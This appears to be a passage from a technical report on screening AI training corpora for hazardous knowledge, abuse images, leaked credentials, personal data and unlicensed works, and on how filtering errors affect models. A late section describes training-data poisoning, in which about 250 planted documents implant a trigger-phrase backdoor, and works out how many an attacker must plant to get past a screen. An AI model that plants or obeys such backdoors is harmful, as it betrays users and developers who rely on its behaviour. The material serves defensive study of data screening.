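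The largest possible cost arises when a developer finds a serious error in the screen after training. If the screen removed too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text. If it removed too little, the dependable remedy is to screen again and train a new model, because unlearning methods are unreliable. For the example corpus, that would cost another $8 million and take months of work. *EngGPT2* puts the cost of its full training at about €500,000, and the Llama 4 models' GPU-hours would cost about $20 million at the October 2026 price.

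Screening the corpus a second time before training is therefore worth the money. If an extra $15,000 pass with a better classifier lowered the chance of retraining by one percentage point, it would save $80,000 on average.

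## Screening for illegal, personal and unlicensed material

A screen for hazardous knowledge can help even if it misses some documents, because the model learns less from what remains. But each forbidden item left in the corpus can be an offence or harm someone, whatever the model learns from it. If the million target documents in the example corpus were all forbidden, a screen with 99.9% recall would leave 1,000 of them. Leaving fewer than one on average would require recall above 99.9999%, and no classifier described so far comes near that.

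Much forbidden material is easier to recognise because a program can find it without judging what a document means. The program can compare an image with a list of known images, or search for strings in the format of a password or key. This matching makes few mistakes about the things it looks for, but it can't find anything that is missing from the list or has an unusual format.

### Matching known abuse images

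Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries. Child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. In hash matching, a developer hashes every image in a dataset and removes any whose hash is on a list, so its staff don't have to look at the images.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so matching hashes finds only exact copies. Two different images almost never match by accident. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. Comparing 5.8 billion images with a list of 16.2 million hashes involves 9.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 3 × 10⁻²². In practice, a wrong removal means the list contains a mistake.

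A perceptual hashing algorithm, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar images similar hashes. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, recommends perceptual hashing because it can find a known image even after someone has resized or compressed it. The developer has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser rule finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images.

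Checking files against lists of hashes takes far less compute than running a neural classifier, but the lists can be hard to obtain. ROOST, which develops free online safety tools, attributes this to scarce documentation and unclear application procedures in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It also points out that newly made images can't match any existing hash.

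### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with accompanying text. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, compiled it from Common Crawl, and Stability AI used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION filtered the list for abuse material before releasing it.

Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used both kinds of hash to find known images, and used classifiers and searches for images similar to a given one to find new ones. The researchers did not view the images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children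 (NCMEC) in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers had examined about 32 million entries, or 0.6% of the dataset, and thought the confirmed figure was probably "a significant undercount". Scaling the count up to the whole dataset would be wrong, because a search like this starts with the entries most likely to contain such images.

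LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had calculated hashes for the images in early 2023, to guard against someone planting false ones, so it could now compare them with the lists without opening any suspicious link. LAION (2024) reports these matches:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
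| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images already known to its partners, and expects that many of them no longer work. A list of known images can't be used to count unknown ones, so it doesn't support LAION's conclusion that the number of suspected links in the dataset was one to two thousand "and not larger".

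The lists appear to have had large gaps, because the two child protection organisations' 16.2 million hashes account for at most 1,147 of the links in the table. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, matched only Stanford's hashes. Some of the images that Stanford suspected but had not confirmed may have been innocent, and others may have been altered copies of listed images, which LAION would have missed because it compared only cryptographic hashes.

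LAION also used a classifier that had already scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe. Most of the images matched by hash scored above 0.99, so LAION removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in its text. This removed 65 million entries, which is about 29,000 for every link matched by hash but only 1.1% of the dataset. LAION gives no estimate of how many unknown abuse images the rule caught or missed.

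Withdrawing the list did not remove the copies other people had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION advises these people to delete every entry in their copy that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. Tens of millions of entries are missing, nearly all of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't show which ones are illegal.

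### Classifiers for new abuse images

A developer needs a classifier to find abuse images that aren't already on a list of known material. Its accuracy is hard to measure because the test images are illegal to possess. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), US law also prevents the company from testing its models' safeguards with such material, even if it is simulated. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that buyers of detection software usually can't find out its error rates.

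In November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier, free to approved organisations, and a model card describing how it works and how well it performs. ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases to train and test the classifier.

OpenAI estimated that on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding as many abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag 1 / 0.52 = 1.9 times as likely to be correct. Neither figure gives the precision, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from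 40% to 80%.

One early user, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. Another, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different services, so they don't show that the classifier worked better at fal.

As ROOST notes, OpenAI explains in the model card why a classifier's precision can be very different on real traffic than on a held-out test set. The main reason is that precision falls with the base rate. In LAION-5B, about one link in 2.6 million was a hash match. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean image in 1,000 would flag about 5.8 million of them, or 2,600 for each matched link. A developer could delete every flagged image without looking at it, but somebody has to check an image before reporting it to the authorities as a crime.

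The classifier also misses abuse images of some groups of children more often than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight its recall by race in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so the share it missed was 2.5 to 4 times as large. An overall recall figure would not show this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in other classifiers, but they can't check because the other developers publish no model cards. OpenAI also reports weaker results for the youngest children and has not tested the classifier on video.

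Some child-safety groups recommend a broader screen that removes all images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, because an image generator trained on both may combine them. Ordinary pictures of children are legal to own, so researchers can measure how well automated methods find them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 such methods on images and their captions. The best method found 94% of the images of children and needed a lot of computing. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions.

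### Credentials

Passwords and access keys get into training data when people publish code or configuration files without removing them. Many keys have a fixed format. Amazon's long-term access keys, for example, have identifiers that begin with AKIA. A program can search for such patterns quickly, but it will also find expired keys, made-up examples from tutorials and random strings that happen to fit.

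A scanner can separate these from real keys by trying each one in a harmless request to the service, such as looking up which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts the key, the scanner counts it as live. This removes almost all false positives because a made-up key won't work.

Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, used this method to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files, or 7.6 petabytes, and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 349 GitHub tokens, 223 of which allowed full write access to their owners' code. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7%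 of the world's population.

A working credential may protect little of value. Many of the 8,594 database logins appeared to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database they opened held only 2.8 megabytes. The number of working logins also depends on when they are tested. Of 6,802 MongoDB logins, 6,121 still worked when Truffle Security used them to measure the databases' sizes.

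The live check doesn't find secrets that the patterns miss, such as a password written in an ordinary sentence. The scanner also can't test a key to a system that it can't reach from outside. Ayrey's count is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't measure recall.

A developer who only wants to clean a corpus can skip the live check and replace every string that fits a pattern with a placeholder. Masking a random-looking string by mistake does almost no harm to the model. Without the check, the developer also avoids logging in to other people's accounts, which may be unlawful, and masks keys that the check would have failed to confirm. The check is more useful for deciding whom to warn.

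Warning the owner of a leaked key also deals with copies, because the owner can make them all useless at once by cancelling the key, a remedy that doesn't exist for a leaked medical record. Ayrey describes an Amazon key that somebody at a Brazilian lending company had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and was copied into other datasets about 18 times. Deleting one copy would leave the key usable from the others unless the company cancelled it.

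### Personal data

Pattern rules also find personal data that has a regular form, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. Some formats have a built-in test, such as the last digit of a card number, which is calculated from the others. Checking that digit removes about 90% of false matches with random numbers.

Names and home addresses have no fixed form, so developers find them with entity recognisers, models that label each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. A recogniser has to use context, since "Jordan" can be a person or a country. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the text is private. The recogniser gives the same label to a minister's name in a news report, which is usually harmless, and a patient's name next to a diagnosis, which is not.

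Developers often mask personal details and keep the rest of the document. A false positive then removes only a few words, so they can aim for high recall. But recall is usually measured per item, and a single missed item may be enough to identify someone. If a screen finds 95% of items and its misses are independent, the chance that it masks every item in a document containing ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real misses are rarely independent, because a recogniser that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time. This leaves some people fully exposed and others fully masked.

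Large language models can judge context better, but running them on a whole corpus is expensive. A staged filter doesn't reduce this expense as easily as it does for weapons knowledge, because a large share of web pages contain names and the first stage would send most of those pages to the language model.

The clean-up of LAION-5B shows how personal data can get past both pattern matching and hash lists. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, gave LAION 399 links to web content that might reveal private information about children. The content was legal, so it was on no hash list. LAION could confirm only some of the cases but removed every matching link as a precaution. People had already found these cases, so the removals don't show how many others the dataset contained.

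OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the share of personal data that its filters catch. A recogniser's recall on a test set may differ from its recall on a corpus, since one trained on news articles may do much worse on forum posts.

### Unlicensed and opted-out works

Whether a developer may train on a novel depends on who owns the rights and what they have allowed. The novel's text doesn't show this, so screens rely on information attached to the work or to the site where it appears.

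Websites most commonly signal which pages automated crawlers should not fetch by listing them in a text file called robots.txt. A rule can apply to all crawlers or only to those it names, and obeying it is voluntary. Following the file takes almost no resources. Developers also keep lists of web addresses to avoid, such as those of known pirate sites.

Both methods identify a location rather than a work. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but another site reprints one of its articles, and that site's robots.txt allows crawling, a developer who follows every rule can still collect the article. The same thing happens when a pirate library moves to a new address, or when a developer uses an archive made before the newspaper opted out.

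A dataset's licence metadata can be wrong or apply to something other than the content. Re-LAION-5B's open-source licence, for example, covers LAION's list of links, not the linked images, which belong to other people. Someone who uploads a copied book can also label it as free to use. Marin's rule of accepting only permissively licensed data, described earlier, therefore depends on its sources' labels being accurate.

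European law makes opt-outs more than a courtesy. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting this. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code published by the European Commission in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Its copyright chapter asks signatories to

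- use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and respect other widely used machine-readable opt-outs;
- avoid getting round paywalls and other technical barriers;
- keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale;
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully;
- give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

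The crawling rules apply to crawlers that the developer runs or has others run for it. They still depend mostly on where a work is posted, so a developer can follow them and collect the reprinted article anyway. The chapter also doesn't limit how many reserved works may remain in a corpus or require developers to measure the number.

Finding copies of books elsewhere requires matching the text itself. If a publisher supplies its books, the developer can search the corpus for long runs of identical words, as Marin does for benchmark tests. Flagging every document that shares 13 consecutive words with a book would also catch reviews and essays that quote it, so the developer would have to set a minimum for how much of a document must match. This method only finds copies of works that somebody has supplied, and it misses translations and close paraphrases.

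The same search could provide the missing error rate. A developer could pick 1,000 articles at random from publishers that have opted out, then search the finished corpus for distinctive sentences from each. If it found 80 of the articles, about 8% of those publishers' articles would have got through, whether from the publishers' own sites or from copies elsewhere.

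## What missed and wrongly removed documents do to the model

Recall and the false positive rate measure a screen's errors on documents, but the effect of those errors on what the model learns matters more. To find out how many errors are tolerable, researchers train two models that differ only in their data, one on the full corpus and one on the screened corpus, and give both the same tests. Training models in pairs is expensive, so most of the models are small and many results come from a single pair.

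### Scores on hazardous and harmless questions

Chen and colleagues drew their screened text from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. At their chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model therefore beat guessing by 8.7 points and the filtered one by 5.8, and

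(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%.

Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is the "33% relative" reduction in the published summary. The raw score fell by 2.9 points, or 9%.

Subtracting the guessing score is sensible, but it makes the percentage a ratio of small numbers and therefore uncertain. If the margins are standard errors, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. Chen's team also picked this threshold after testing a range of them, which tends to favour a lucky result. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to remove. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, these scores mean that it knew about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. The filter caused no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge.

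EleutherAI trained larger models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. For both the main pretraining data and the data for the final stage, it used either its blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier, which gives four combinations. It then tested the models' biological knowledge with a multiple-choice test and a cloze test. The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The cloze test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

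| Screen on main data | Screen on final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

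On the cloze test, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they lost only 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage, fairly close to Anthropic's figure. A developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the screen had removed all of the knowledge, or half or less of it.

Some of the remaining score on the multiple-choice test probably comes from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions. Some could also come from real knowledge that the model can recognise but not produce. The scores don't show how much comes from each.

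The general tests show how much single training runs vary. One filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and it's hard to see why removing virology would help with that. On the other general tests, the five models' averages are within one point of each other. The four filtered models differ by at most three points on either biology test, and those differences may well be chance too.

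The classifier's threshold was 0.0105 in all of these runs that used it. EleutherAI also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which removed less than half as many documents from the final stage, but did not include that model in these tests. Testing it would have shown whether a screen that removes far less clean text works nearly as well.

Results from large commercial models are scarce. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only from the stages after pretraining. Constantin reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement. It may have learned a good deal about security from ordinary web text during pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

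### Removing documents or removing tokens

Small models often do little better than guessing on tests even without a filter, so researchers also measure loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from a set of educational web pages, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest, and measured the loss on medical papers. They worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If it needs only a tenth as much as the filtered model used, the filter has caused a tenfold slowdown.

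For the largest models tested, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing individual tokens caused one of more than 7,000 times. When developers increase the amount of text in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. On medicine, then, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters after document filtering, and about as good as one with 22 million after token filtering.

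The larger slowdown figure, 7,000, is less certain than it looks because it seems to come from extending the trend past the smallest model in the study. By the same arithmetic, that model used about 1/870 of the compute of the largest. But other tests also found that token filtering had the stronger effect. The token-filtered model's answers to ordinary health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering did less damage.

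A document filter keeps any page that is mostly about something else, including its medical sentences, and a model can learn a surprising amount from those. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Poor classification doesn't seem to explain why document filtering was weaker than token filtering, since the document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), though the two were scored on different labels.

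Rathi and Radford also varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medicine, models trained on token-filtered text had a lower loss on biology, so token filtering was more selective as well as stronger.

So far, there is better evidence that token filtering is stronger than document filtering than that it is more selective. Glarou and Jaggi tested both on billion-parameter models. Document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, while token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering did over twice as much damage in both subjects, so these results don't clearly show that it is more selective. However, they tested each filter at only one strength, and a document filter strict enough to match the damage to medicine might have hurt biology more than token filtering did.

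The effect also depends on how different the target is from the rest of the data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an unfiltered model trained with 65% of the compute, a slowdown of only 1.5 times. Stories about deadlines use much the same words and plots as other stories. Medicine has its own vocabulary, including drug names that a model can't learn from text about unrelated subjects.

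### Bigger models

Several groups have found that filtering has a larger effect on bigger models. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and left virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language out of the training data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the omitted subjects and stayed small on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models still improve as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, which have more to learn from.

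This trend is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few supplied by a search tool.

### What a model learns from the documents that remain

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested the effect of misses. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the content to filter out. They knew the language of every story, so they could set exactly what share of the Spanish the filter missed. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a small share.

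Loss tends to fall as a small power of the amount of text, so a model learns far more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones. Kaplan and colleagues found a power of about 0.095 for ordinary text. If the same power applied to the target documents alone, a screen with recall *r* would multiply the model's loss on target text by (1 − *r*)^−0.095. The table applies this formula to the example corpus.

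| Recall | Target documents left | Target tokens left | Rise in loss on target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 200 million | 17% |
| 95% | 50,000 | 50 million | 33% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 million | 55% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 million | 93% |

In this model, every tenfold cut in the remaining documents raises the loss by the same factor. Going from 99% to 99.9% recall removes only 9,000 more documents but raises the loss by as much as removing the first 900,000. The exact percentages are unreliable because a language model also learns about the target from related clean text, which limits how high the loss can go. But the general pattern fits the Spanish experiment, and it means that a screen with 80% recall may weaken the unwanted knowledge much less than one would expect from that figure.

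To study both kinds of error, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some clean ones. The classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in 20 raises that to about 15%. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters at several error rates and found that the first additional errors weakened the filter most, and later ones progressively less.

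A classifier with an 11% error rate could produce a 7,000-fold slowdown because many of its disagreements with the reference labels were probably mistakes in those labels, or borderline words that teach little medicine. Randomly flipped labels also do less harm than real errors in one respect, because they spread the misses evenly. A real classifier might miss nearly every forum post or every page in French, and leave the model with complete accounts of some topics.

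A developer with an unreliable classifier can lower its threshold until it misses very little, and accept the loss of clean text. Rathi and Radford argue that this can work if the developer also trains a larger model. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In their experiment, stricter thresholds gave larger models a better trade-off between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities, although they also made the models worse at other subjects. However, they tested this only with their best classifier. A poor classifier may score some target documents so low that no reasonable threshold would catch them.

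Other methods are designed to make missed documents less harmful. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the network for the target subject and let documents labelled as targets change only that part. Once that part has begun to specialise, unlabelled target documents mostly change it as well. The developer deletes it after training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but needed 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Roland and colleagues use a related method and report that it removed unwanted abilities far better than filtering when only some of the target documents had labels. No one has tested either method at the scale of a frontier model.

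A model can learn some of the targeted ability even when the filter misses nothing. Maiwald and colleagues selected viral proteins for removal by their recorded organism, so their filter missed very little. They then tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations in those proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on filtered data still improved 36% as much as those trained on unfiltered data, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). That improvement must have come mostly from what viral proteins have in common with other proteins. High recall is therefore good evidence that the documents are gone, but the developer still has to test the model.

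### What the model loses

In most of these experiments, wrongly removing text did little damage, and the damage was in subjects close to the one being filtered. In Anthropic's tests, it was mainly in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on other science. The protein models' performance on non-viral proteins stayed about the same.

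Filtered models keep their general ability partly because researchers usually replace the text they remove. Anthropic trained both of its models on the same number of examples, and EleutherAI repeated a little of its remaining text to reach the full 550 billion tokens. False positives in these experiments therefore changed the mix of subjects but not the amount of training. A developer who has already used nearly all the good text available would have to repeat more of it or train on less.

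Replacing removed documents can also repair some of the damage to neighbouring subjects if the new documents cover them, as they did in one version of EleutherAI's filter. But it can't restore facts that appear only in the removed documents. Broad tests such as MMLU have few questions about any one speciality, so filtering could remove most of a model's knowledge of a family of harmless viruses without visibly changing its average score.

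Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model had learned to separate words it had practised predicting from words it had not. That is enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions, and the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another.

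Filtering seems less useful when the target is a kind of behaviour, such as abusive language. Maini and colleagues found that models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. EleutherAI tested some of those models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suggests that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents, but can be rude or obliging without training on any particular document. The model may even need training on harmful text to recognise it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It is a reason not to expect a screen for toxic text to work as well as a screen for virology.

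#### Bias from the filter

A filter can also change how a model represents people. In 2022, OpenAI reported that removing sexual and violent images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 made the word "woman" 14% less common in the captions but "man" only 6% less common. When asked for a picture of a chief executive, a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while a model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

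OpenAI suggested two explanations for the imbalance. The original images may have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifier may also have been biased. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to images that resembled the ones the filter had removed.

The same thing can happen with text. A filter for disease-related hazards might remove a larger share of the pages about countries where those diseases are common, and a filter trained on English might be unreliable on other languages. Counting how often selected words, languages and places appear before and after screening would have caught the problem with DALL-E 2, and it takes little compute and no trained model.

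### How long the effect lasts

Anyone who can train a filtered model further on the missing material can restore at least some of the lost ability. For the protein models described earlier, this cost more for larger models but never more than about 80 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that undoing the filter in EleutherAI's language models would cost less than 100 dollars.

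That estimate assumes the person already has suitable text. EleutherAI notes that WMDP's tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material, and thinks collecting good data could become an attacker's main obstacle. This is plausible for an amateur but less reassuring about a group with trained biologists, who may need the model least.

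Filtering still lasts longer than most safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as the post-training safeguards EleutherAI tested. They also still lacked knowledge of the hazardous biology after further training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the other safeguards. This matters because many users fine-tune open models for innocent reasons.

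Filtering's advantage over unlearning isn't always so large. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Unlearning also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi made the effect of filtering harder to undo with DETER, which also trains the model against some of the removed documents. With DETER, a model with a billion parameters needed 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone to bring its loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered level. Their smallest model needed three times as much. DETER had little effect on general ability, though performance in biology fell slightly more than with filtering alone.

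Even at twenty times as much, the compute needed to undo DETER in these models was trivial. However, predicting medical papers well depends partly on style, which a model learns quickly. On medical questions, the model trained with DETER was still behind the filtered one at the end of the test. It is not known how much of this difference would remain after a determined effort to undo DETER in a frontier model.

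### Whether closed models need filtering

O'Brien, a lead author on EleutherAI's study, writes in an online summary that simple filtering seems effective at preventing unsafe knowledge, though with limitations and open questions. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers have no control over them after release. A company that keeps its weights private can also check every prompt and answer with classifiers, and ban users. For such a company, filtering is worth the knowledge it removes only if it adds to these protections.

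Anthropic considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided it was a poor fit, according to an employee who works on preventing misuse. Removing only very specific information had fairly small effects. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have taken out much ordinary biology and chemistry too, and made the models much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

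The published experiments give some support to each of these points. A drop of 2.9 points is small, and overly strict filtering hurt performance in chemistry and biology. EleutherAI's filtered models also did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

EleutherAI replies that if a search tool can find the answer, so can the user, and the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the model can read fifty papers, identify which method suits the user's equipment and explain why the last attempt failed.

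Supporters of filtering point out that jailbreaks get past classifiers too, and Rathi and Radford consider filtering the safer option until other safeguards improve. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without any classifiers. Scientists could use a separate, access-controlled model, as suggested earlier.

Maintaining several versions is expensive, though. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. The article describes a method by Roland and colleagues that puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can switch off. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge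 for any method to separate.

The disagreement is hard to settle from public evidence. Anthropic's employee gave no figures for how much the company removed, how the filter worked or how much science the models lost. EleutherAI's results are detailed, but they come from models that only just reached 50% on the standard version of the biology test. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor guide to whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. The compute needed for screening matters little either way. Testing two much larger models, one filtered and one not, on realistic laboratory problems would help most.

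### Documents planted on purpose

When knowledge builds up over many documents, each target document a screen removes leaves the model knowing slightly less. A screen with 80% recall is therefore useful, one with 95% is better, and one with 99% is better still. Documents planted to change a model's behaviour are different, because a small number may be enough to do so.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough to do this at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

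In the example corpus, 250 documents would be one in 40 million, and ordinary target documents would outnumber them 4,000 to 1. If someone planted 5,000 documents and the screen removed 95% of them, 250 would remain and the attack might still work. At 99% recall, the attacker would have to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, which is more work but still possible for someone who can publish web pages automatically.

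Real recall would probably be far lower, because a classifier learns to recognise a subject and planted documents needn't be about that subject. They can look like recipes or product reviews with a strange phrase in them. A screen for weapons knowledge isn't trained to flag such documents, however well it does on its own test set. Developers may catch more of them by looking for unusual phrases that recur across many pages, or by checking where documents came from.

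Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. It isn't clear that a few hundred documents could make a much larger model do something more complicated, such as writing insecure code for one particular company, or that the effect would survive further training after pretraining. But a developer worried about planted documents would still need an absolute limit on how many get through, probably in the low hundreds or fewer, however large the corpus is. A developer screening for virology can choose a tolerable residual rate instead.

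## Accepting or rejecting a screened corpus by random sampling

After choosing a tolerable residual rate, a developer has to check whether the screened corpus meets it. A corpus of 10 billion documents is too large to read in full, but reviewers can read a random sample and use it to accept or reject the whole corpus. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling, and factories have used it for about a century. It works fairly well for text, but target documents are so rare that the sample has to be very large, and reviewers' mistakes can easily outnumber the targets they find.

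### Lots, samples and acceptance numbers

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to accept or reject manufactured goods by random sampling. The US military later used the method to test bullets, because firing every bullet would have left none to ship (*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute).

A lot is a group of items that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. The inspector draws a random sample of *n* items, counts the defects and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than *c*, the acceptance number. In a screened corpus, the items are the documents the screen kept, and a defect is a target document the screen missed.

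A sampling plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve gives the probability of accepting a lot at each defect rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that samples 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. This plan accepts 93% of lots in which 3% of items are defective, 50% of those with 7% defective and 11.5% of those with 12% defective.

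Any sampling plan carries two risks. The producer's risk is the probability that it rejects a good lot. The consumer's risk is the probability that it accepts a lot with the highest defect rate the buyer will tolerate. When the lot is a corpus, the developer bears the producer's risk, because a wrong rejection means screening the corpus again unnecessarily. Anyone the model could harm bears the consumer's risk.

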